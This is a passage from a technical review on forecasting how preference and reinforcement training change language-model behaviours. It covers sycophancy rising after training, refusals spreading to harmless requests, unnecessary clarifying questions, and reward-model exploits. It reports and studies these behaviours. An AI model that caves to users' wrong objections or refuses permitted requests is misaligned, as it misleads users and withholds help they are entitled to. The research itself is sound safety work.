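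This result depends on the test. The 52-billion-parameter model in the last column of the table above also appeared in the 2022 study, and Sharma and colleagues found that two other kinds of sycophancy rose during its training. Many of the 2022 questions ask for opinions, so a model can agree without endorsing anything false. A pretrained model may agree simply because text that expresses a view often continues to express it.

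*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) compared successive checkpoints of three open models. Each cell below lists the percentages of sycophantic responses for the base model, after instruction tuning, and after preference training, in that order.

| Test | SmolLM3 3B | OLMo 3 7B | Tülu 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up a correct answer when the user objects | 65.9 → 53.4 → 48.0 | 78.4 → 60.5 → 63.8 | 59.0 → 50.9 → 45.1 |
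| Sides with the user's stated opinions | 71.4 → 91.8 → 91.8 | 71.6 → 79.6 → 81.8 | 72.1 → 84.8 → 92.0 |
| Validates the user or avoids direct advice | 41.2 → 76.6 → 74.2 | 52.9 → 83.9 → 87.9 | 47.5 → 74.5 → 73.7 |

Instruction tuning changed these scores by 19 percentage points on average, and preference training by 3.5. Preference training raised sycophancy in four of the nine cases, lowered it in four and left it unchanged in one. Always predicting more sycophancy would therefore have been a poor forecast, unlike always predicting longer responses.

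These models learned from pairs of answers through direct preference optimisation (DPO) or a related method, without a separate reward model, so the table can't test a forecast for PPO. It does show why the choice of starting policy matters. On the last test, OLMo 3's score rose from 53% to 84% before preference training began. If the rate were the same for every prompt, p × (1 − p) would be 0.25 for the base model and 0.14 for the instruction-tuned one. For the same agreement gap, a forecast from base-model samples would be nearly twice as large as one from instruction-tuned samples, and the gap would probably differ between the two models.

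Later training stages can also change sycophancy. OLMo 3's agreement with users' opinions rose from 81.8% to 93.5% when preference training was followed by reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can check. This was a larger change than preference training had made to any score in the table, and a forecast based only on the preference stage would have missed it.

### A rise that the preference data did not show

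Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, found a much larger effect of preference training on OLMo 3 7B. They took 1,000 multiple-choice questions that the model answered correctly and challenged each answer in 11 ways. The model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time after instruction tuning and 32% after DPO. In Yang and colleagues' most comparable test, the corresponding scores were 60.5% and 63.8%. That test used mathematics and medical questions, and the user objected up to four times with increasingly strong arguments, which may be why the model gave way so often even before preference training.

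Anyone forecasting from agreement in the preference data would have missed this rise and expected sycophancy to stay the same or fall. Blank and colleagues used a language model to rate how far each answer endorsed the user's stance. Agreement appeared in 5.9% of the preferred answers and 6.4% of the rejected ones. When only one answer in a pair endorsed a false premise, that answer was preferred 10.6% of the time.

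The source of the answers did predict the rise in sycophancy. In about half the data, the preferred answer came from Qwen3-32B and the rejected answer from the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B. The larger model gave in to challenges 22.5 times as often as the smaller one. When Blank and colleagues trained only on these pairs, OLMo's sycophancy reached 35%. When they swapped the labels so that the smaller model's answers were preferred, it fell to 0.6%.

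They then trained 15 models on answers from different pairs of writers. The logarithm of the ratio between the two writers' sycophancy rates explained 76% of the variation in the trained models' rates. This is a fit to finished runs, but it suggests that sycophancy could be forecast with little work from the writers' rates, without scored samples from the starting policy.

Blank and colleagues present the neutral data as a problem for Shapira and colleagues' account, in which preference data favour agreement and the reward model learns to favour it too. The data are less of a problem for the covariance forecast itself, because DPO's implicit reward (the change in an answer's log-probability relative to the starting model) could favour giving in to a challenge even if the training pairs don't visibly favour agreement. Only 4% of the data were multi-turn conversations, and almost none contained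 such a challenge, so the pairs could not have revealed a gap in favour of agreement on these prompts.

A developer could look for that gap before running DPO by training an ordinary reward model on the same pairs and using it to score the starting policy's replies to challenged answers. But the reward model might miss the effect, because it would have to learn the same faint differences between the two writers and apply them to a kind of conversation that was rare in its training data.

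## How well were refusals and other behaviours forecast?

Nobody seems to have published a test of a refusal forecast, which would involve scoring a model's refusals before training and then checking how its refusal rate changed. Wang and colleagues list refusals among the behaviours their method could forecast, but they tested it only on formatting, length and quality. The only related work is a handful of studies that measured how training changed refusals and two projects that forecast other things.

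The covariance forecast would be simple to calculate for refusals. A refusal is a yes-or-no behaviour, like agreeing with a false belief, so the forecast is again proportional to P × (1 − P) and to the reward gap, where P is now the chance of a refusal. The price forecast would not work, because deleting a refusal leaves no answer to score.

It is difficult to forecast refusals from the overall refusal rate alone, because a model may be nearly certain to refuse some requests and nearly certain to answer others. If a model has a 50% chance of refusing each request, P × (1 − P) is 0.25. If it refuses half of the requests 99% of the time and the other half 1% of the time, P × (1 − P) is 0.0099 for each request, and the forecast for the same reward gap is about 25 times smaller. The overall refusal rate is 50% in both cases, so a developer would have to sample each request many times to tell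 them apart.

*Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), a study of how users and models react to refusals, used five public reward models that developers often use for RLHF to score five ways of responding to the same queries. Scores like these show which kind of refusal earns more reward, but a forecast also depends on how often the starting policy uses each kind.

### Refusals that no reward depended on

Training can change refusals even when the reward has nothing to do with them. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) started with a partly pretrained 1-billion-parameter OLMo model. They trained one copy on 500 million more tokens of web text and another on 500 million tokens about harmful requests, including unsafe draft answers and critiques of those answers. Both copies then received the same instruction tuning, which taught them to refuse. After this tuning, their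 scores on refusals, instruction following and general ability were within about one percentage point of each other.

Lu and colleagues then used GRPO to train both models to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Accuracy rose from near zero to about 59% in each. The refusal rate on harmful requests fell by 16.9 points in the web-text model and 6.1 points in the safety-text model.

A covariance forecast would have predicted no change in refusals for either model, because there is no reason to refuse an arithmetic question and so refusals would not vary among the training answers. Scoring answers to harmful requests would also have given a forecast of zero, since none of them contains a correct divisor and all would score zero. The tilted optimum for such a reward leaves every answer to a harmful request exactly as likely as before. The lost refusals must have come from the way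 a network generalises, since the same weights produce its answers to arithmetic questions and harmful requests.

*Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025) uses the tilted optimum to derive an upper bound on how far a safety score can drift, and concludes that reinforcement learning with rewards a program can check preserves a model's guardrails. Such a bound may not hold in a real training run, because the results from Lu and colleagues show that training can change answers the optimum would leave unchanged.

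Tracking KL divergence during training might not reveal the problem. As *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) explains, if the average KL on a set of prompts is κ, the average rate of any behaviour on those prompts can change by at most √(κ/2), so a KL of 0.02 nats limits the change to 10 percentage points. This limit applies only to the prompts and context in which the KL was measured. Training runs normally log KL on the training prompts, so a small value there does not limit how much refusals can change in ordinary chat.

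DPO on 60,000 pairs chosen for helpfulness also affected the two OLMo models differently. Averaged over three tests, refusal fell by 32.2 points in the web-text model and 24.0 points in the safety-text model. In models trained earlier on both web text and safety text, refusal fell by an average of 21 points when the safety text came last and 36 points when it came first.

A forecast based on the starting refusal rate would therefore have been the same for models that ended up with very different rates. One possible explanation is that the models began with equal refusal rates but different confidence. If one model refuses a request 99.9% of the time and another 90% of the time, and training cuts the odds of refusal by a factor of 20 in both, the first will still refuse 98% of the time but the second only 31%. Repeated sampling before training could show whether this happened, but it would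 not predict how much training would cut the odds.

The difference between the two kinds of pretraining text may matter less in practice than these figures suggest. When Lu and colleagues added the same 500 million tokens to a model that had trained on 4 trillion, the safety text's advantage under DPO shrank from 9.1 points to about 0.5.

### Refusals that were part of the reward

Developers also deliberately train models to refuse. Bai and colleagues found in 2022 that training for harmlessness could make an assistant evasive. The *Beam Model Technical Report* gives recent figures for a much larger model. Reflection first trained an "alignment teacher" with GRPO, then trained the final model to imitate both this teacher and a second one for reasoning and agentic tasks. Safety tasks made up 5% of the alignment teacher's training, with five harmful requests for every harmless one. A judge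 gave credit for refusing or redirecting a harmful request and for answering a harmless one.

The table shows the relative change at each stage. The last column compounds the other two.

| | Reinforcement learning | Imitating the teachers | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing or redirecting harmful requests | +8.3% | −4.4% | +3.5% |
| Answering harmless requests | −10.5% | +9.9% | −1.6% |

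During reinforcement learning, the model became less likely to answer harmless requests, even though the safety reward gave credit for answering them. Within each harmless prompt, the covariance between answering and this reward is positive or zero, so a forecast from the safety reward could not have predicted the fall. Most likely, the model learned to refuse harmful requests, which were far more numerous, and the refusals spread to harmless requests that looked similar. Other rewards may have contributed, such as the credit Reflection gave for declining to answer a factual question when unsure.

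Reflection saw another behaviour spread in this way. Some of its customer-service tasks required the model to ask the user for missing details. After training on them, the model began asking unnecessary questions in ordinary conversations, and Reflection had to add a penalty. Averaging covariances over prompts leaves out such spillover because it treats each prompt as unaffected by training on the others.

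The second stage then reversed most of the change on harmless requests, so even a perfect forecast of the reinforcement learning stage would have been misleading about the released model. Refusals also varied with model size. In early versions, increasing the alignment teacher from 100 billion to 501 billion parameters with the same data and recipe reduced unnecessary refusals by 48.7%, while the pass rate on harmful requests fell by 3.1%. Samples from a small model may be a poor guide to refusals in a large one.

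### Starting rate and reward advantage in the Beam forecasts

Reflection did forecast other behaviours of the alignment teacher, using the idea from population genetics that a gene's future frequency depends on how common it is now and how much it helps its carriers. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, behaviours in the instruction-tuned checkpoint were a useful guide to behaviours after training, but their frequency could change dramatically. The forecast therefore combines a behaviour's starting share, P, with its reward advantage, g. The reward advantage is the difference in mean reward between answers with and without the behaviour, measured in standard deviations within a group of answers to the same prompt. A few dozen scored groups from the checkpoint are enough to estimate both P and g.

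The equation follows from a simple model of GRPO. The group's mean reward lies between the two kinds of answer, so answers with the behaviour have an average advantage of (1 − P) × g and the others have −P × g. Training raises or lowers each kind's log-weight (its log-probability before normalisation) in proportion to how common it is and to its advantage. With c as the constant of proportionality, the behaviour's log-weight changes by c × P × (1 − P) × g per step, and the alternative's changes by the same amount in the opposite direction. The gap between the two is the log-odds of the behaviour, log(P/(1 − P)), so

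change in log-odds per step = 2 × c × g × P × (1 − P).

Reflection fitted c on one completed run and reused that value for other runs. Behaviours with a positive g become more common, those with a negative g become rarer, and those with a g near zero keep their starting share.

A behaviour's share of answers before training is not enough to forecast its share afterwards. Suppose two unwanted behaviours each appear in 5% of the starting checkpoint's answers. If training raises the log-odds of one by 3 and lowers the log-odds of the other by 3, the first will appear in 51% of answers and the second in 0.3%, whereas a forecast based only on the starting checkpoint would have been 5% for both.

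The reward advantage alone would be just as misleading, because at the tilted optimum the same gain of 3 takes a behaviour from 0.1% to only 2%. Reflection's equation gives the rare behaviour an even smaller rise, because it multiplies the gain by P × (1 − P), which is about 48 times smaller at 0.1% than at 5%. With the same advantage, a behaviour that starts at 0.1% would reach only 0.103% in the number of steps that takes one from 5% to 51%. The tilted optimum has no such factor, so the two kinds of forecast disagree most about rare behaviours, which are also the hardest to measure from samples.

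Reflection's method for teaching the model to admit ignorance is consistent with this pattern. The checkpoint rarely declined to answer factual questions, so reinforcement learning had few abstentions to amplify. Reflection first added instruction-tuning examples, about two thirds of them abstentions and one third correct answers. During reinforcement learning, the reward was 1 for a correct answer, 0.5 for an abstention and 0 for a wrong answer, so abstaining had a higher expected reward than answering whenever the chance of being right was below one half.

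To choose the training questions, Reflection scored 16 answers to each candidate and discarded those where all 16 earned the same reward, because the model could learn nothing from them. Confident errors became less common during training, while accuracy on questions the model already knew stayed about the same. The developers used the scored samples to make sure a behaviour could change in the direction they wanted.

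### How accurate were they?

The most extensive test was of forecasts for the reward itself. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the scores within each group, so the covariance forecast for the reward equals that standard deviation. The *Beam Model Technical Report* therefore predicts that each part of the reward will rise at a rate of c times its standard deviation, where c is a constant. With c fitted on a single run, the predicted gains had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual gains across 318 training runs.

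Reflection compared this with a forecast from pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. The pass@k forecast had a correlation of 0.46 with the actual gains. For a reward that only marks answers right or wrong, pass@k is the success rate of best-of-k, so this is also evidence about best-of-n as a forecast. Pass@k indicates how much the model could gain, but not how quickly. For example, a model that solves every task 50% of the time has a pass@8 of 99.6%, so it could gain about 50 points. One that solves every task 10% of the time has a pass@8 of 57%, so it could gain 47 points. But the spread of rewards is 0.5 for the first and 0.3 for the second, so the first should initially improve 1.7 times as fast.

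The two correlations correspond to 62% and 21% of variance explained. This is a strong result for so many runs, but reward is probably easier to forecast than its side effects because training increases it directly. Correlation also ignores errors in overall scale, so forecasts could be double the true value in every run and still have a correlation of 1.

Accurate reward forecasts also do not show that the equation for behaviours is right, because the two equations give different answers when the behaviour is success itself. If the model succeeds 1% of the time, the success rate rises about 50 times as fast under the reward equation as under the behaviour equation.

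The evidence on behaviours is more limited. With the same c, the equation correctly predicted whether various misbehaviours would become more or less common under different reward functions. Reflection used the forecasts to design filters and reward changes to reduce two of them (overuse of templates to structure answers and unnecessary markdown formatting). This is a rare example of developers using such forecasts on a large production model. But the report gives no overall score for the behaviour forecasts comparable to the correlation of 0.79, so their accuracy is hard to compare with Wang and colleagues' results on formatting.

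Another result from the same project shows that models can look alike at the start and still train differently. Reflection rewrote the reasoning in its multi-turn instruction-tuning examples to be more concise and less formulaic. The checkpoint trained on the rewritten examples was no better in head-to-head comparisons of conversational quality, but it improved much faster with an identical reinforcement learning recipe. A wider spread of rewards could explain this, and if so, scoring samples beforehand would have revealed that spread.

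### Predicting a run from other runs

PoEM, a method from Hamidieh and colleagues, uses models that have already been trained, which avoids the question of learning speed. Suppose a starting policy refuses 30% of borderline requests, training it for harmlessness quadruples the odds of refusal, and training it for helpfulness halves them. If each run reaches its tilted optimum and there are only two possible responses, an equal mix of the two rewards should multiply the odds by √4 × √0.5, or about 1.41, which would raise the refusal rate to 38%.

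PoEM estimates the weights for a new reward by scoring a set of sampled answers and finding the mixture of trained models whose changes in log-probability best match the scores. About 100 prompts with four answers each were enough in the main tests. Under GRPO and DPO, which discard the scale of the reward, the mixture tended to move too little, so Hamidieh and colleagues increased its strength by a factor calculated from the starting policy's samples.

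When the new reward was a mixture of old ones, PoEM was often about as accurate as repeating the training run. For mixtures of mathematical accuracy and length, PoEM was in two of three cases closer in KL to the trained model than a second run was. For nine mixtures of simple text measures, such as readability and sentence length, PoEM's median error in reward equalled that of a second GRPO run, although the second run was closer on six of the nine.

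When Qwen3-1.7B was trained by GRPO to call software tools with a large reward for brevity, PoEM predicted shorter reasoning than training produced. Hamidieh and colleagues left out some tool-calling runs in which a model trained on a combined reward failed to learn the required format within 100 steps, even though a model trained on the format alone learned it. A mixture of trained models might well have predicted success in those runs, so leaving them out makes the method look somewhat better.

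### Knowing when to trust a prediction

A new reward may favour something that none of the earlier runs changed. Hamidieh and colleagues therefore calculate a coverage score on prompts they did not use to fit the weights. The score is the share of the new reward's variation among answers to the same prompt that the trained models' changes in log-probability can explain. To test it, they used models trained from Qwen3-0.6B, repeatedly leaving one out and predicting it from the rest. The table gives the median share of the reward gain that PoEM recovered, and how often its prediction was closer in KL to the left-out model than the starting policy was.

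| Training | High coverage: gain recovered | High coverage: closer | Low coverage: gain recovered | Low coverage: closer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO on text measures | 55% | 9 of 9 | 22% | 5 of 11 |
| DPO on text measures | 69% | 3 of 9 | 29% | 0 of 11 |
| PPO on reward models | 60% | 4 of 5 | 43% | 3 of 5 |

Three of the 23 predictions with high coverage failed, all with DPO, compared with 15 of the 27 with low coverage. A prediction counts as failed here if it recovered less than half of the gain and also ended no closer than the starting policy. The coverage score was clearly useful, but less so as a fixed rule. The threshold of 0.3 for the two rows on text measures came from an earlier test on the same models. All ten reward models in the last row were below it, so the researchers split them at the median instead. In a different set of four reward models, coverage was always below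 0.12, yet PoEM recovered 56% to 83% of the gain.

Predicting reward alone may not have required the trained models. For the ten reward models in the last row of the table, PoEM recovered a median of 56% of the gain from PPO, while best-of-16 sampling from the starting policy reached 60% without any trained models. However, two policies can earn the same reward in different ways, as a test with an 8-billion-parameter reward model showed. Several models trained on smaller reward models from the same family each earned most of the reward, but their combination was closer to the PPO-trained model than any of them was alone. On 325 of 347 prompts, the combination was also closer to the PPO-trained model than a second PPO run was.

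High coverage cannot rule out a rare exploit. Suppose that one answer in 1,000 exploits a flaw in the reward model and scores 10 × β higher than the others. The tilted optimum would produce such an answer 96% of the time, but four samples per prompt would usually not include one, and the coverage score would not change. Hamidieh and colleagues warn about this case and have not tested whether PoEM can predict unintended effects.

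Hamidieh and colleagues came close to testing refusal forecasts in one experiment. They used PPO to train Qwen3-0.6B on scores for helpfulness and for safety, and about half of the training prompts were harmful requests. They then used PoEM to predict the results of training on three mixtures of the two scores. With fitted weights, its median error was 7% of the reward gain. They report no refusal rates for these models, but counting refusals in the models' outputs would show whether PoEM had predicted those too.

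## How far from the KL-regularised optimum did trained policies stop?

In Wang and colleagues' main test of length and formatting, policies moved only 20 to 25% as far as the tilted optimum implied. Researchers have studied this shortfall by varying β and checking whether behaviour changes as the optimum would. For a few small models, they have also measured the distance to the optimum directly.

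### What should happen when β changes

Take a single feature f, such as the number of headers, and suppose that each header adds v points to the reward. Suppose also that training can only multiply each answer's starting probability by exp(θ × f) and renormalise, so that one number, θ, describes how far the policy has moved. A small increase in θ raises the mean of f at a rate equal to its variance, Var(f). The average reward therefore rises at a rate of v × Var(f), while the KL penalty rises at a rate of β × θ × Var(f). The natural policy gradient divides out the variance, which leaves

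change in θ per step = η × (v − βθ).

At the start, θ is zero and moves at a speed of ηv. The penalty then cancels more and more of the reward, until θ stops at v/β. After t steps,

θ = (v/β) × (1 − exp(−ηβt)),

and the mean of f has changed by roughly Var(f) × θ. This is the relaxation equation, the source of the multiplier in the covariance forecast. Its time constant, the number of steps it takes to cover 63% of the distance, is 1/(ηβ).

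If a developer halves β, the final change should therefore double, the policy should take twice as long to reach it, and the initial speed should stay the same. If the penalty had no effect, only the prediction about speed would hold, and the change would keep growing.

### A test with three values of β

Wang and colleagues tested these predictions with RLOO, not PPO. They took three checkpoints of the Qwen3 policy from their main test and trained each for 400 steps against the placebo, and separately against a reward model that gave more reward for headers, bold text and list markers. They did this at three values of β, for a total of 18 runs. They then fitted the relaxation curve to the difference in formatting between policies trained against the two reward models.

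| β | Final change (elements per answer) | Time constant (steps) | Initial speed (elements per step) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0025 | 7.4 | 42 | 0.150 |
| 0.005 | 6.0 | 28 | 0.122 |
| 0.01 | 3.9 | 17 | 0.137 |
| Log-log slope, observed | −0.46 | −0.67 | −0.07 |
| Log-log slope, tilted optimum | −1 | −1 | 0 |

A slope of −1 means that doubling β halves the quantity. At the observed slopes, doubling β reduced the final change by only 27% and the time constant by 37%. As predicted, the initial speed hardly depended on β. The curves did level off, so something was limiting how far the policies moved, but its strength depended on β much less than predicted.

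The slopes also varied between checkpoints, from −0.59 to −0.24 for the final change and from −0.95 to −0.30 for the time constant. At the checkpoint with the −0.95 slope, the time constant behaved almost as the optimum implies.

### An extra regulariser?

Wang and colleagues suggest that the optimisation also pulls the policy towards its starting point, which is equivalent to adding a constant, β0, to the KL coefficient, β. The final change and the time constant would then both be proportional to 1/(β + β0), and the initial speed would still not depend on β. A β0 of about 0.0065 best fits the three curves, which is larger than two of the three KL coefficients tested.

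With β0 at 0.0065, the final change at the smallest β should be 0.0165/0.009 = 1.83 times the final change at the largest. The observed ratio in the table was 7.4/3.9 = 1.90, while the tilted optimum implies a ratio of 4. The time constants fit less well. Their ratio should also be 1.83 but was about 2.5.

The model with β0 fitted the curves almost as well as one with a separate final change and time constant for each β (squared errors of 172 and 165), and far better than one with β0 fixed at zero (648). But the estimates for individual checkpoints ranged from 0.0034 to 0.0186, and the relaxation curve described length poorly.

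The relaxation equation could fit well even if there were no extra pull. It treats the variance of the feature as constant, but the tilted optimum itself responds less to further increases in 1/β as the covariance shrinks, and that flattening would also look like a positive β0. Wang and colleagues rule out one version of this explanation, that answers had no room for more formatting, because the count still rose from 38.5 to 51.9 elements per answer as β fell. A gradual levelling-off could still explain the fit.

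### A second test, in both directions

Later, Wang and colleagues ran a similar experiment, again with RLOO, using one reward model that favoured formatting more and another that favoured it less. They set β at 0.00125, 0.005 and 0.02 across 27 runs. The best estimate of β0 was 0.0029 for the reward model that favoured formatting more and zero for the other.

A pull towards the starting policy should resist changes in both directions, so the estimate of zero is evidence against the simplest version of this idea. But neither estimate is very reliable, because more than 10% of answers hit the length limit in all six runs with an edited reward model at the smallest β, and in two other runs.

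The results at β = 0.02 do not have this problem. After the reward fell, the drop in formatting was about 90% of what the covariance forecast with 1/β implied. After the reward rose, formatting increased far less than forecast. The next table compares the forecasts for the increase with the observed change, calculated by multiplying the published ratios by the published forecasts. All figures are additional formatting elements per answer.

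| β | Covariance / β | Covariance / (β + 0.0029) | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 14 | 12 | 3.6 |
| 0.005 | 55 | 35 | 12 |
| 0.00125 | 218 | 66 | 21 |

With β0 included, the observed change is about a third of the forecast at every β. The extra coefficient accounts for how the final change depends on β, but not for its size. This could not be seen from the fit, because the overall size was a free parameter. One reason for the gap may be that the covariance shrank during training, by about a third at the last step for β = 0.02.

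The forecast of 218 additional elements is also implausible for answers of at most 1,024 tokens. The true optimum must be much lower at small β, so these figures overstate how far the policies were from it. The forecast of 14 at β = 0.02 is possible, but the policies added less than four.

### Measuring the distance directly

The distance can also be calculated from the training objective, which equals β log Z minus β times the policy's KL divergence from the optimum. The objective's maximum is β log Z, so dividing a policy's shortfall from that maximum by β gives the divergence in nats.

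When β is small, a policy can be far from the optimum and still score almost as well on the objective. For example, when β is 0.005, a policy 10 nats from the optimum scores only 0.05 points lower. A training curve that has levelled off is therefore weak evidence that the policy has reached the optimum.

Measuring the distance requires log Z. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, showed how to estimate it for short texts. Their method writes many texts in parallel, one token at a time. A learned function estimates how well each partial text will eventually score, and the method copies promising texts and drops poor ones. The resulting weights give a lower bound on log Z, and including one text known to come from the target distribution gives an upper bound. The closer the two bounds are, the more precisely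 log Z is known.

Zhao and colleagues used this to measure the KL divergence between PPO-trained policies and their optima in both directions. KL from the policy to the optimum is large when the policy writes texts that the optimum rarely would, and KL from the optimum to the policy is large when the policy rarely writes texts that the optimum would.

| Task | Starting model | Policy to optimum (nats) | Optimum to policy (nats) |
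|---|---|---|---|
| Writing toxic stories | TinyStories | 0.98 | 1.32 |
| Writing one-star reviews | GPT2-Medium | 1.04 | 0.87 |
| Filling in text before a given continuation | TinyStories | 19.4 | 14.1 |

Both starting policies are base models, unlike those in most tests of forecasts. The reward was the logarithm of a classifier's probability that a story was toxic or that a review had one star, with β set to 1. In the third task, the policy had to write 15 tokens that would make the next ten likely.

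A distance of one nat means that the policy's own texts are typically about 2.7 times as likely under the policy as under the optimum. This is close enough for many forecasts, although the frequency of a particular behaviour could in principle differ by up to 70 percentage points. On the third task, the distance was about 1.3 nats per token, so the trained policy was very different from the optimum.

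On that task, distributional policy gradient, a method that learns from samples of the target, came within 13.3 nats of it in one direction and 4.9 in the other, so the network itself was not the only obstacle. On toxic stories, however, PPO came closer to the optimum than all five other methods by the policy-to-optimum measure. PPO can therefore get near a tilted optimum, but these results involve small models, short texts and mild optimisation pressure. Nobody seems to have published comparable measurements for a large assistant trained with PPO against a preference-based reward model.

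### Causes that experiments have isolated

Experiments have isolated three causes of departure from the optimum, but in toy models or with training methods other than PPO.

One cause is the way developers implement the KL penalty. Training software has to estimate the KL divergence from sampled text. The simplest estimate, K1, is log(q/p), where q and p are the trained and starting policies' probabilities of a sample. Another, K3, adds p/q − 1 to K1, a term that averages zero and usually reduces noise. Both estimates give the right KL on average. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Comedy of Estimators* that RLHF with PPO subtracts the estimate from the reward, while GRPO popularised adding it to the loss, the quantity the software differentiates to update the weights.

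Adding the KL estimate to the loss can give the wrong gradient, because automatic differentiation ignores how a change in the policy changes which answers it samples. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) shows that K1 in the loss has an average gradient of zero, so it imposes no penalty. For a single choice between answers, K3 in the loss penalises the reverse divergence, KL(p, q) instead of KL(q, p), which leads to a different optimum.

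The difference between the two optima grows as β shrinks. For the "Why is the sky blue?" prompt with β at 0.5, the essay has a probability of 76% under the tilted optimum and 71% under the optimum for the reverse penalty. With β at 0.1, the two-sentence answer has a probability of about 0.01% under the tilted optimum but 7% under the reverse-penalty optimum. A forecast based on the tilted optimum would then underestimate the probability of the two-sentence answer by a factor of more than 600.

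The effect depends on how far the policy is from the reference model. When Tang and Munos trained an instruction-tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics with β at 0.001, K3 in the loss and a correct gradient gave similar rewards at the same KL. They suggest that the two divergences are nearly equal while the policy is close to its starting point. They also trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one, where the initial distance was much larger. There, the correct gradient steadily reduced the KL, but K3 in the loss made little progress.

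Shah and colleagues compared all four combinations by training the base model Qwen2.5-7B and the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics with RLOO.

| | K1 | K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Subtracted from the reward | Correct gradient, stable | Biased gradient, partial or complete collapse |
| Added to the loss | No penalty on average, often unstable | Biased gradient, stable |

Of the two stable combinations, K1 in the reward gave higher accuracy than K3 in the loss for Qwen with β at 0.05, by a relative 6% on mathematics tests and 19% on science questions. These figures are evidence that the choice of combination matters, but they don't measure distance from the optimum.

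Biased KL gradients are therefore more likely to be a problem for GRPO than for PPO, which usually has the penalty in the reward. They are also unlikely to explain β0, since Wang and colleagues put the penalty in the reward too. PPO's penalty can still become unreliable with dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training, because the same text gets a different probability each time. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) turned dropout off in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, an open reproduction of an early summarisation study.

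A second cause is that each update uses few samples. Tang and Munos trained a policy that chose among only 100 options, so they could calculate its distance from the optimum exactly. Even with correct gradients, the distance stopped falling before it reached zero, and it ended lower when they used more samples per update (they tried 4, 16 and 64). Language-model training also uses only a few answers per prompt, but it averages over many prompts and takes much smaller steps, so the size of the effect there is unknown.

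The third cause is limited capacity, when the network can't represent the optimum. In *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, Dymetman (2026) built an example in which a text has three tokens from a vocabulary of three and earns a reward if the first and last tokens match. Nine of the 27 possible texts qualify. The policy's choice of last token can depend only on the middle one, so it can't copy the first. Dymetman used exact gradients, so sampling noise can't explain any distance from the optimum.

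The trained policy gave 97% of its probability to the three texts that repeat a single token when β was 0.2, and to just one text when β was 0.1. The tilted optimum would have kept all nine in nearly their original proportions. A forecast from the optimum would correctly predict that almost every text earns the reward, but it would be badly wrong about which texts appear. Large networks are much more flexible than this one, and Dymetman's extension of the result to them is a qualitative prediction.

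### Loss of diversity

The example resembles the common complaint that reinforcement learning makes a model's answers less varied. The optimum may also be less varied than the starting policy, so a loss of variety does not by itself show that a policy missed the optimum. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) proposes separating the two effects using the chance that two samples are identical.

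For the sky prompt, this chance is 58% under the starting policy and 64% under the tilted optimum with β = 0.5. If a trained model wrote the essay 95% of the time, the chance would be about 91%. Reaching the optimum would account for only six points of that 33-point rise, and the other 27 would come from moving past it.

When the reward only marks answers right or wrong, the size of the KL divergence from the starting policy gives a simpler check. The optimum leaves the proportions among correct answers unchanged, and Dymetman shows that its divergence is less than −log of the initial success rate. For a prompt that the model initially solves 10% of the time, the limit is 2.3 nats. A policy that has moved further than this on that prompt cannot be at the optimum for any β.

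Training without a KL penalty has no tilted optimum to stop at. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) finds that diversity keeps falling without the penalty, and that adding it preserves some diversity but lowers accuracy on the training tasks.

### Causes that remain conjectures

Early stopping must leave some PPO runs short of the optimum, but nobody seems to have measured how much it contributes. It may do little harm to forecasts. If updates followed the natural gradient and the network could represent any distribution, a run that stopped after t steps would be exactly at the tilted optimum for a larger coefficient, β/(1 − exp(−ηβt)). After one time constant, this is about 1.6 times β. The forecast would then need a different scale but would otherwise be right. This fits Gao and colleagues' finding that a KL penalty affected gold reward in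 the same way as early stopping. Early stopping cannot explain β0, though, because the formatting curves had already levelled off.

Clipping is another possible cause. PPO usually makes several updates from one batch of answers. For each token, it compares the current probability with the probability at sampling and removes the incentive to push their ratio past a set limit, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes. Wang and colleagues mention clipping and finite step sizes as possible sources of β0, but tested neither.

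There is a theoretical reason to doubt that clipping alone is responsible. At the tilted optimum, the reward minus β × log(q/p) is the same for every answer. In the sky example, this value is 1 − 0.5 × log(0.76/0.30) = 0.535 for the essay and 0 − 0.5 × log(0.24/0.70) = 0.535 for the two-sentence answer. If the baseline is also 0.535, every advantage is zero, so updates don't change the policy, with or without clipping.

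Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026), in *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient*, use this property to show that a policy at the optimum can stay there when trained on answers from an older policy, provided that the update includes the KL penalty and the right baseline. By the same reasoning, clipping might slow a policy down or keep it from reaching the optimum, but it would not move a policy already there. The argument depends on the network being able to represent the optimum, which may not be true in practice.

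It also assumes an accurate baseline. PPO's baseline comes from a value function, a small addition to the network that learns to predict the reward minus the KL penalty. If its predictions are wrong, advantages at the optimum are no longer zero, and clipping or old samples could then make these errors push the policy steadily away from the optimum. The runs by Wang and colleagues used RLOO, which has no value function, so this can't explain their shortfall.

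The only evidence on PPO's value function is indirect. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) compared PPO with an algorithm that learns values differently, on summarisation and dialogue. Across a range of KL coefficients, the two reached very similar rewards at the same KL. PPO's value function is therefore unlikely to have lowered its reward much relative to this alternative, but both algorithms could have stopped equally far from the optimum.

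## Why did forecasts fail under strong optimisation?

Forecasts of length and formatting mostly stayed accurate for 200 training steps, but forecasts of the proxy-gold gap (proxy reward minus gold reward) did not. People often edit a reward model to narrow this gap.

Wang and colleagues forecast the gap in the same experiment that tested formatting and length. They used the same covariance formula, with the gap in place of length.

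The developer needs gold scores for the sampled answers, but doesn't need to know which behaviours will widen the gap.

### A ranking that reversed

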